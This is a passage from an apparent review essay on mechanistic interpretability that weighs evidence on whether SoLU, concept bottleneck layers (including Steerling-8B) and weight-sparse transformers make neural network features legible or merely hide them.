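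They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and rated another 60 neurons from it. Its score fell about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's, so LayerNorm may account for some of the gain in legibility, although it is also suspected of allowing features to be hidden. But the score was only about 12 points from either model's, a difference too small to be sure of with 60 neurons.

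A bigger problem is that the raters saw only strong activations, measured before LayerNorm. If every neuron in the layer activates weakly on a token, that token ranks low for all of them and rarely appears in the passages raters are shown. After LayerNorm, the same token can rank as high as any other. The ratings therefore left out the inputs on which lower-tier features would have their effect.

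One of the three raters marked only about 20% of ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked roughly 60% for SoLU. After talking to this rater, Elhage and colleagues had the impression that the rater was stricter and less willing to ignore small activations. They suggested that SoLU's benefit might be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability. But SoLU shrinks small activations before anyone looks at them, so a strict rater has less to object to even if the neuron only looks clean at that stage.

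The procedure also showed raters no text that fit a neuron's theme but did not activate the neuron, except by accident. A rater could therefore label a neuron "music" when it responded to only some of the text about music. Nanda (2023), who co-wrote the SoLU paper, called the SoLU metrics "somewhat limited" in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* and asked other researchers to repeat the ratings on smaller models and look for better measures.

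Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have a single meaning at weak ones too. They later reported that further experiments had made them less optimistic about this, at least when someone deliberately tries to make the large activations monosemantic. They concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. The figures of 35% and 60% are still good evidence about the strongest activations, but they are not evidence that SoLU neurons have fewer meanings overall. *Neuron to Graph* treats them as if they were, and says it chose a SoLU model because more of such a model's neurons represent a single feature.

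The evidence for some of the gain does not rest on strong activations alone. In a one-layer model, an MLP neuron affects the output only directly, so researchers can check a guess about the neuron against the tokens it makes more or less likely. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that is active on base64, an encoding that represents data as strings of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. Its output weights make mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. The neuron's effect on the output therefore matches the text it responds to, which is the standard for a legible neuron.

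The team found many other neurons like this in larger models, though they checked those less carefully. Three neurons in early layers respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Others distinguish between the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in web pages. A neuron in a middle layer responds to numbers only when they are counts of people. A neuron in a model's last layer activates on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time. The team chose these examples from an informal exploration that was not designed to compare SoLU models with ordinary ones. Still, they easily understood many neurons in the early MLP layers of SoLU models, after trying hard to understand those layers in ordinary models and making almost no progress.

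### The evidence that SoLU hid features

If weak activations carry features of their own, they should occur on text unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning, and LayerNorm should make them more prominent. To check this, Elhage and colleagues collected examples at many levels of activation, before and after LayerNorm, for a variety of neurons that seemed interpretable. Their strong impression was that many more of the examples after LayerNorm did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning, especially those on which the neuron was only slightly active.

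One of the researchers then did a rough check on a single neuron, which responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fit this description. At low levels of activation, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm. The researcher knew which stage each example came from, and Elhage and colleagues warned that this could have biased the result, but they thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

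Later papers have often described this result less cautiously. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says that the SoLU paper "found" that the polysemanticity had moved into other neurons and the LayerNorm. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the weakly active neurons as remaining polysemantic, with many features compressed into them, and cite this as a reason to constrain the connections of the whole network instead of one layer's activity. The SoLU paper itself uses words such as "suspect" and "may", and its direct evidence was unrelated text at weak activations.

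LayerNorm would produce some of the same effect even without hidden features, so that observation is weaker evidence than it appears. When every neuron in a layer has an activation near zero, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it enlarges the activations, whether they represent a useful feature or random noise. To distinguish the two, one would have to ablate the weak activations after LayerNorm and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

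The left/right count also lacks a comparison with an ordinary neuron. Weak activations tend to be less pure in models without SoLU as well. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract a feature for Arabic script from an ordinary one-layer model. They found that 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script when the feature was strongly active, but only 25% were when it was barely active. Concluding that SoLU made weak activations less pure would require the same count for neurons from a matching model without SoLU.

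The claim that SoLU made hidden features harder to read than before has the least support. Elhage and colleagues made it cautiously and still considered SoLU an improvement on balance. They did not name any lower-tier feature, or identify a feature in an ordinary model and then find it in a less readable form in a SoLU model. Their results are equally compatible with features that were spread over many neurons in the ordinary model and stayed that way, in which case SoLU only made them easier to overlook.

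How hidden the features are also depends on where a researcher looks. The later layers receive the values after LayerNorm, which are as easy to read as the values before it. On tokens where a lower-tier feature has a large effect, it is also large in the values after LayerNorm. The feature is still difficult to identify because it is spread over many neurons, but ordinary models already had that problem. Reading the values after LayerNorm would not help much if SoLU had pushed these features into more complicated patterns than in ordinary models, but nobody has measured whether it did.

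### LayerNorm as an ordinary aid to training

The other main evidence for hidden features is the recovery in performance. Elhage and colleagues argued that SoLU hurt performance by suppressing superposition, and that performance recovered once LayerNorm allowed superposition again. They called this circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. But LayerNorm might instead have helped by making training easier, as they originally intended.

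The extra LayerNorm also helps models that have no lost performance to recover. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021, *NormFormer*) added three operations to each layer of ordinary transformers, most of which used GeLU. One was a LayerNorm between the activation function and the output weights, as in the SoLU models. They wanted to even out the gradients (the signals that tell each weight how to change during training), which were much larger in early layers than in late ones. With all three operations, models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation.

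When Shleifer and colleagues removed only this LayerNorm from a version of the 125-million-parameter model, its perplexity rose from 15.88 to 16.14. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so removing the LayerNorm raised the loss by ln(16.14/15.88) ≈ 0.016 nats.

In the SoLU paper, a 5% difference in model size corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats. If loss keeps changing at that rate with the logarithm of size, SoLU's penalty, which is equivalent to making the model 30–50% smaller, is about 0.07 to 0.14 nats. The benefit that Shleifer and colleagues measured is roughly a ninth to a quarter of that. So the ordinary benefit of LayerNorm probably explains some of the recovery, but it would have to be several times larger in SoLU models to explain all of it.

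Fixing the scale might matter far more with SoLU than with GeLU. SoLU's outputs vary enormously in scale from one token to the next, as the layer with 3,072 neurons shows, and weights that have to cope with such variation may be hard to train. Shleifer and colleagues also found that a simpler normalisation, which rescales the vector without subtracting the mean, worked equally well. Both explanations depend on rescaling, so this result does not help to decide between them. The 16-layer model with LayerNorm but no SoLU could help. If its loss were well below the ordinary model's, much of the recovery would be due to better training. Elhage and colleagues used that model to separate the effects of SoLU and LayerNorm on legibility.

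A LayerNorm after SoLU does not always restore performance in image classifiers. Hollard and colleagues added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to several small vision networks and trained them to sort small photographs into ten classes. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in designs from the MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 families, but by about 1% in a design modelled on ConvNeXt. In MobileNeXt, it fell by 42% with the usual batch normalisation, but by only 4% with LayerNorm throughout.

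Hollard and colleagues interpret a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the design relied on interference between features, which SoLU removed. This assumes that SoLU does little else. But in MobileNetV3, they found that feature directions overlapped more with SoLU than without it, the opposite of its intended effect. They measured accuracy and overlap but did not ask people to interpret anything, so the experiment can't show whether the networks became more legible.

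SoLU's placement also differs between the language models and the vision networks. In the language models, SoLU acts on the neurons inside the MLP layer, and a matrix of output weights then recombines them. In the vision networks, SoLU and LayerNorm act on the final output of each block, just before the network adds it to the running sum, so there are no weights in between to turn a faint pattern over many units into something else. This difference might explain why LayerNorm repaired the damage in the language models but often failed to in the vision networks, though nobody has tested the same placement in both.

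### Follow-up experiments on small language models

Nanda's list of open problems included searching for the hidden features in a one-layer SoLU model he had trained. He suggested checking how much LayerNorm's scaling varies between inputs, and looking for neurons with weak activations but large effects on the output and for tokens on which the whole MLP layer has a large effect but no single neuron does.

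Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried all three at a hackathon. They first fed the model various texts and recorded the factor by which LayerNorm multiplied the layer's activations. With ordinary sentences, and with the word "ice" repeated, the factor grew roughly with the logarithm of the text's length. With random words, it was highest at about 15 tokens and fell steadily after 25. So LayerNorm enlarges some inputs more than others, as the two-tier hypothesis requires, but it would do so in any model whose activations vary in size.

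The researchers then ablated the weakest 10% of activations at each position after LayerNorm and recorded how much the loss changed. They hoped to find a distinct group of weak activations with large effects, but found none, even when they repeated the test with all activations. They also picked out positions where ablation raised the loss but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm did not scale these positions up more than others. Finally, they looked for tokens on which the layer had a large effect but no single neuron did, and again found no compelling evidence. They concluded that the question was unresolved.

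This is only weak evidence against hidden features. If a feature is spread over 100 neurons, each carries about 1% of it, so ablating any one should hardly matter. The plots of weak activations against their effects would then show no distinct group, as they did. A better test would ablate many weak activations together. The check on scaling is weak for a different reason. Bagiński and colleagues compared average values before and after LayerNorm, but LayerNorm sets the average to zero before its learned adjustments, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much it enlarged the pattern. They also used a small set of prompts and warned that they had not checked their results carefully.

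Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used a different method to compare SoLU and GeLU. They joined the first part of one small model to the last part of another, using three- and four-layer models that Nanda had trained. They put a linear map between the two parts and trained it to translate one residual stream into the other, leaving all other weights fixed. The combined model should predict text well if the first model's residual stream contains the information the second model needs, in a form that a linear map can convert.

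At every layer tried, starting with the SoLU model and finishing with the GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that a GeLU model's residual stream contains useful information that a SoLU model's lacks. They add that tests of the complete models do not easily show this.

If they are right, SoLU models may have dropped some features rather than hidden them. LayerNorm scales a lower-tier feature back up, so the feature passes through the output weights into the residual stream at normal strength, and a linear map could carry it to the other model. Missing features would cause problems where the two models are joined, but features that were only faint between SoLU and LayerNorm should not.

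But the gap may come partly from the second half of the combined model. Brown and colleagues also joined each model to itself, in which case a perfect map would leave everything unchanged. SoLU joined to SoLU did better than GeLU joined to GeLU, which they take as a sign that SoLU models are easier to join. A GeLU model followed by the last part of a SoLU model might benefit from this too. They point out that both mixed combinations did worse than GeLU joined to itself, so difficulty in training the map can't be the only cause of the losses. It could still partly explain why the two mixed combinations differ. The models had at most 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for much larger ones.

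Nanda's models would allow a more direct comparison. For each size from one to four layers, he trained a SoLU model and a GeLU model from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. A researcher could choose features such as "this text is in base64" and use probes and ablation on both models to test whether SoLU moved them into less readable forms or left them as they were. Nanda guessed that the two models' neurons would be "totally different". If so, only a feature-by-feature comparison would be informative.

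## Networks whose units are tied to named categories

SoLU encourages a layer to give features their own neurons, but training determines which features those are. Missing features are therefore hard to look for, because nobody knows in advance what the layer should contain. Other experiments tie a network's units to categories that people have already labelled in the data. A researcher can then check whether a unit carries information about anything besides its labelled category, and where the network stores information that has no label.

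### Lowering and raising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained image classifiers to have more or fewer units that respond mainly to one class of image, to test whether networks need such units. Earlier studies had mostly ablated units in already trained networks, with conflicting results. Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units.

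The networks were convolutional, and a unit was one feature map, meaning a single detector that scans the whole image. For each unit, Leavitt and Morcos averaged the activation over all images of each class. They defined the unit's class selectivity index as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With ten classes, a unit that responds to only one of them scores 1. A unit that responds equally to two classes and ignores the rest has a μ_rest of μ_max/9, so it scores 0.8. One that responds equally to five classes scores about 0.38, and one that responds equally to all ten scores 0.

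Because the index is differentiable, it can be part of the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean SI).

The mean is taken over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it, with a strength set by the magnitude of α.

Penalising selectivity did little harm, and in one network it helped:

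| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

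Rewarding selectivity was much more damaging. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive α tested lowered accuracy significantly, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. At α = 0.7, when accuracy had already dropped, most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs. This is evidence against the explanation that units achieved a high selectivity index by staying silent on nearly all images.

A low selectivity index can be misleading, because a network can move selectivity from single units to combinations of units without losing any. It can store each class as a pattern over many units, none of which favours a single class, and the next layer can recombine them. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways.

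They first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate best. Rotating one set, or mixing its units in any other reversible linear way, does not change the result. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points. Penalised networks were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other at every value of α except the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty had only rotated selectivity away from single units, the penalised networks should have been as similar to ordinary networks as to each other.

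That result shows that the networks differed by more than a rotation, but some selectivity could still have moved from single units into combinations of units. In a second, more direct test, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear projection of its activations with the highest class selectivity they could find. The selectivity of the best projection fell as the penalty increased, whereas it would have stayed the same if selectivity had only moved. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same, perhaps because they are so close to the output. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that the penalty had mostly suppressed selectivity and not just rotated it into combinations of units.

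Leavitt and Morcos removed one kind of legibility and looked for it elsewhere in the network, which is the reverse of the concern about SoLU. Their experiments with a positive α are closer to that concern, and the loss of accuracy suggests that those networks dropped useful features. But class selectivity is a poor measure of legibility. A unit that detects vertical edges is easy to understand, yet it responds to images of almost every class, so rewarding selectivity discourages it. The loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence about designs that let each unit represent whatever feature the task requires.

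### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which ties units to more detailed categories than the final classes. The first part of the model turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for named concepts such as "black wings". The second part predicts the answer, such as the species, from those scores alone. Training requires people to label the concepts in each example, but users can then see which concepts a prediction depends on, and they can correct a wrong score to get a new prediction.

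Most such models use soft scores, which are numbers on a continuous scale instead of a yes or no. Two birds with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 both count as having black wings, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell them apart in some other respect. Researchers call it leakage when a concept unit carries information beyond its label.

Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in 2021 in models whose two parts train together. Training them together rewards the first part for passing on anything that helps with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that leakage also occurs when the first part finishes training before the second begins.

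In one experiment, a model had to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. It had only two concept units, "is a four" and "is a five", and the researchers removed every four and five from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always no, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A model that used only these correct answers would be right 50% of the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

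The extra information came from how a classifier computes its score. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it roughly indicates where the image lies among all the others. An image's position along the single direction in which the images vary most is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy, and the "four" unit's activation had a correlation of −0.72 with that position. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) similarly explains that the concept scores are a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of its structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the data, leaked information in this way, and that the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

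Their next experiment shows a network hiding a particular feature. Each example came from three independent random numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The model had one unit for the sign of the first number and another for the sign of the second, but none for the third. The third number's sign determines the answer only when the first two signs differ.

Mahinpei and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A model given only the true signs of the first two numbers can identify half the positive examples with certainty, but the other half are tied with half the negative ones. Its AUC is therefore 1 − 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, which matches their measurement for such a network. The bottleneck model reached 0.999. Its information about the third sign had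 to pass through the two units that carried other labels, and each of those units predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

The third sign is fully a hidden feature. The model used it, since otherwise it could not have scored above 0.875, but a list of the units and their labels would omit it, even if the list also recorded how well each unit predicted its own concept. The experiment shows how labels can make a partial account look complete, but it does not show that the feature was harder to find than it would have been in an ordinary network, which has no labels.

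One possible remedy is to add an unlabelled unit that could represent the missing feature. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this, but the unit did not reliably learn the third sign. Over repeated runs, it predicted that sign with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4. This figure is hard to interpret because a unit with an AUC near 0 tracks the sign almost perfectly but in reverse, which is just as informative as tracking it directly. Stronger evidence against the remedy is that the labelled units still leaked, meaning that they predicted each other's concepts, with AUCs above 0.6 in every version trained, including one with a labelled unit for each of the three signs.

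They also tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between the units. In a model trained to classify digits as less than 4 or not, every part of the concept layer still carried information about all three of the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". Removing the correlation between two quantities does not make them independent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, even though x determines x².

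### Dropping features or letting them leak

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write Cᵢ for the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the activity of its unit, and Y for the answer to the task. The unit leaks information about the task if

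I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

and it leaks information about another concept j if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). Researchers usually have to estimate these quantities, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) is one attempt to do so.

In the odd-or-even experiment, the true labels never vary, so they carry no information about the answer. The answer has one bit of uncertainty, and being right 69% of the time requires at least 0.11 bits of information. The two units together therefore leaked at least 0.11 bits.

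Most work on concept models treats leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign, because people rarely label every concept a task needs. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly unless it gets that information another way. When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of labelled concepts in an experiment on a standard set of bird photographs, missing concepts harmed models that limit leakage more than models that allow it.

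If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer must either drop the unlisted features or hide them. Limited capacity can force the same choice, but here it arises because people have named only some of the features the network needs, even though the layer may have room for the rest.

Critics of leakage, including Havasi and colleagues in 2022, argue that it makes corrections unpredictable, because someone who changes the score for "black wings" may also change other information the unit carries. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that training can prevent this if the loss also penalizes poor predictions made when all the concepts have their correct values. That would make corrections safer, but users still could not see what else the model was relying on.

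Espinosa Zarlenga says that if a concept model's list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts cannot fully explain its predictions, whether or not the model leaks. This seems too strong. If the concept units pass on only a yes or a no and there is no other route to the answer, those values determine the prediction, and anyone who has them can reproduce it. The prediction may be worse, but the concepts account for it, which is not true of a leaky model's concept labels even when its predictions are good.

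### A language model with a concept layer

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026) applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of text in any order instead of always predicting the next one. The researchers also trained smaller models, starting at around 10 million parameters, to see how the design scales.

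Labelling concepts by hand was impractical at this scale, so the company built an automated system. It sorted millions of documents into a library of 33,732 named concepts, then labelled the training text with them, one short passage at a time. The concepts range from broad subjects such as politics to narrow ones such as Mediterranean cuisine, and some describe tone.

The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer and before the step that scores each possible token. It splits the final vector, h, into three parts:

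h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, represents the known concepts. The model computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results to get k̂. It computes the second part, û, in the same way for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and whose meaning depends on training. The third part, ε, is the residual term, which is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two.

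Each token's score is a linear function of h, so it splits exactly into contributions from each known concept, each unknown concept, and the residual. Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the parts always add up to h, and the finished model scores tokens from the same vector it would have used without the split. The concept layer therefore blocks nothing by itself, since the residual, like the LayerNorm after SoLU, lets through whatever the legible part leaves out. Here, though, researchers can measure the residual and switch it off.

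Only training pushes information into the concepts. One loss term trains the known concepts to match the labels, another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the rest of h, and a third penalises correlation between the two parts. Training also deletes the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to keep the model from depending on it.

Madsen and colleagues take the absolute size of each part's contribution to a token's score and calculate the fraction that comes from known and unknown concepts together. This concept share was 85% after the main training run, 88% after a second stage with more mathematics and code, and 89% after training to follow instructions.

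These figures combine known and unknown concepts, so they can be high even if the named concepts contribute little. A share of 89% therefore doesn't mean that people can read 89% of what the model does. The measure also ignores cancellation, because it adds the sizes of contributions regardless of sign. Suppose the known concepts add 4 to a token's score, the unknown concepts subtract 3.5, and the residual adds 0.5. The concept share is 7.5/8, or 94%, but the final score is only 1, and the residual's contribution is half that size.

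Unknown concepts can still have recognizable meanings. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters, and the word "you" in six languages. To interpret an unknown concept, the company looks at the tokens whose scores the concept raises most. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model itself, most unknown concepts scored 0.20–0.30 and most known ones 0.35–0.45, but a language model that examined the tokens rated the two groups about equally clear. Both checks assess a concept's effect on the output, not whether the concept is active only on text that fits its label.

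The unknown concepts are also hard to treat as separate. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues store the unknown concepts' vectors as a product of two smaller tables, which confines all 101,196 vectors to a space of at most 256 dimensions. By the capacity bound, each has on average at most 256/101,196, or about 0.0025, of a dimension. Madsen and colleagues say that their design avoids superposition, which is true in one respect, because the model computes a separate activation for every concept and nobody has to untangle them. But so many vectors overlap that many different mixtures of unknown concepts add up to the same û. How much of a prediction belongs to a particular unknown concept therefore depends on which mixture the model happened to learn.

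### Removing the residual

Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters in two versions, one with the residual and one in which only k̂ + û reaches the output. Without the residual, the concept share was 100% by construction, because nothing else contributed to the output. But the model was much worse, so they kept the residual. Without it, loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

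The ablation shows that a concept share of 100% is not evidence of a better explanation, because a design change can produce it while making the model worse. It also suggests that the residual carries information that this model depends on and its concepts do not supply, which would make this a case where the labelled part omits features.

The drop may have other causes. The residual contains h itself, so during training it gives the prediction loss a direct path back to the transformer. Without that path, the transformer may learn less well. The same doubt applies to the LayerNorm in SoLU models.

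The size of the unknown part may matter too. This experiment again confined the unknown concepts to 256 dimensions, out of 2,304 in h. Removing that limit in a separate comparison raised the concept share from about 80% to 90%, so at least some of the information in the residual is there because the unknown part is too small to hold it. An earlier version of the design supports this explanation. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a concept layer with no residual and no such limit on the unknown concepts. In three sizes of two kinds of model, average accuracy on five tests was almost the same with the concept layer as without it. A residual may therefore be unnecessary, but moving its information to unknown concepts makes that information readable only if people can interpret those concepts.

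Removing the residual from a finished model gives a different result from training without it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, reports that deleting the residual from Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several standard tests. Training randomly deleted the residual, so the model learned to work without it, but the residual still helped the rest of the model to learn. The finished model may therefore depend on it very little, even if a model trained without one would be much worse. Small average effects could also hide the loss of rare features.

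Neither experiment shows that the concept layer made any feature harder to read. Steerling-8B has labels for part of h and keeps the rest in a known place, whereas none of h is labelled in an ordinary model. If the features in the residual are spread over many dimensions, they may have been spread over just as many without the concept layer. Finding out would require the same feature-by-feature comparison that is still missing for SoLU, using features absent from the concept library.

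### Whether the named concepts mean what they say

The residual is at least openly unlabelled. Information that leaked into the known concepts would be harder to notice, because it would sit under a label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculation of its effect on the output would still be exact, but anyone who read the result as the effect of sports would be wrong.

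To limit leakage, the model's own concept activations are sometimes replaced with the correct labels during training, so that the prediction loss cannot adjust them to carry extra information. In another experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this substitution was either still made half the time or phased out. The loss and test scores were the same in both cases. But when a language model rated how well each concept's top tokens matched its name on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was about 3.7 with the substitution and 2.6 without it. So the names can become much less accurate with no visible effect on the loss or test scores.

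They later phased out the substitution for Steerling-8B itself, at the end of a much longer training run, and the rating stayed at about 3.8. Correct labels may matter most while the model is still learning the concepts.

The separation between known and unknown concepts was less stable. Madsen and colleagues track it with the same measure of correlation that they penalise during training, where lower is better:

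| Stage of training | Concept share | Match between names and top tokens (1–5) | Correlation between known and unknown parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 85% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Second stage | 88% | 3.77 | 1.55 |
| Instruction training | 89% | 3.81 | 2.86 |

The correlation stayed low for about the first two thirds of the main run, then rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes in the training schedule, which made the model fill in more heavily masked text and rely more on its own concept activations. Nothing in their small-scale tests had suggested this would happen. The second stage reduced the correlation, but instruction training then raised it to its highest level, while the other two measures, the concept share and the names, continued to improve. Someone who followed only those two would have thought the model was becoming steadily easier to understand.

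Even a correlation of zero would not rule out leakage, as the experiments with concept whitening showed. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output is a linear function of the three parts, so linear overlap would distort the accounting of each part's contribution. The measure is well suited to checking that accounting, but it does not test whether "sports" also carries information about gender, since both could be in the known part, where the penalty does not apply.

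All these measurements concern the last vector in the model. The 32 transformer layers that produce it have no concept units, so even a perfect concept layer would show which concepts the model ended up with but not how it arrived at them. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head", and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's own summary, calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". The concept layer could make the neurons in those 32 layers easier or harder to read. For their study of scaling, Madsen and colleagues trained models of the same kinds with and without the concept layer. Comparing the neurons in these models could help show whether the layer has either effect, but they used the comparison to measure how much the concept layer reduces performance.

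## Transformers built with few connections or explicit logic

Constraining every layer of a model is more ambitious than labelling its final vector, because it aims to let people trace a computation from the input to the prediction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero.

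A weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary MLP layer, every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading one concept over many coordinates leaves fewer connections for other things. This creates pressure during training to keep each concept in one place.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in a layer.

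Gao and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size without first subtracting the average. Before any learned rescaling, RMSNorm turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), so inactive units stay at zero, whereas LayerNorm would make them negative. RMSNorm can still enlarge a weak pattern, but the researchers read the residual stream after this step and so saw the values the next layer receives. The people who rated SoLU neurons saw only values from before normalization.

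### A circuit for closing strings

To find out how a model performs a particular task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of it that could do the task alone. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They gave every node in the model an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single coordinate of the residual stream at the point where a layer reads or writes it. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the switches to minimize both the loss on the task and the number of active nodes. A switched-off node stays at its average activation over the training text. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them (the edges) form the circuit. The target loss was 0.15, at which a circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

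One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies the most information (the "value") from the tokens whose keys match best. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active after an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
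2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It copies a positive or negative number to the end of the string, which makes the model predict a double or single mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers fixed everything else at its average. Ablating only the nodes in a task's circuit severely damaged performance.

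The circuit's two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 may matter on other text, so the circuit explains what these parts do in one task but not necessarily everything they do. However, Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes kept the same meaning across the whole range of training text.

The researchers also worked out a circuit that predicts whether one or two closing brackets come next by counting how deeply lists are nested. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. From this the researchers predicted two errors. A long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat, and an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the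 average and make the model treat a flat list as nested. The complete, unpruned model made both errors, which is good evidence that the circuit describes the model.

This second circuit is much harder to separate from the rest of the model. Its six main channels have 283 edges to other parts, and the description leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 edges between them. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand in total, and each took about a day. They had chosen these circuits because they looked simple.

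### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on general text. For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them. This fits the capacity argument that features interfere less when they have more room.

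However, counting edges favours sparse models. If five neurons each read from ten coordinates, as in a dense model, they have 50 edges. If each neuron reads from only two, they have ten. The count falls by a factor of five, but there are just as many units to interpret.

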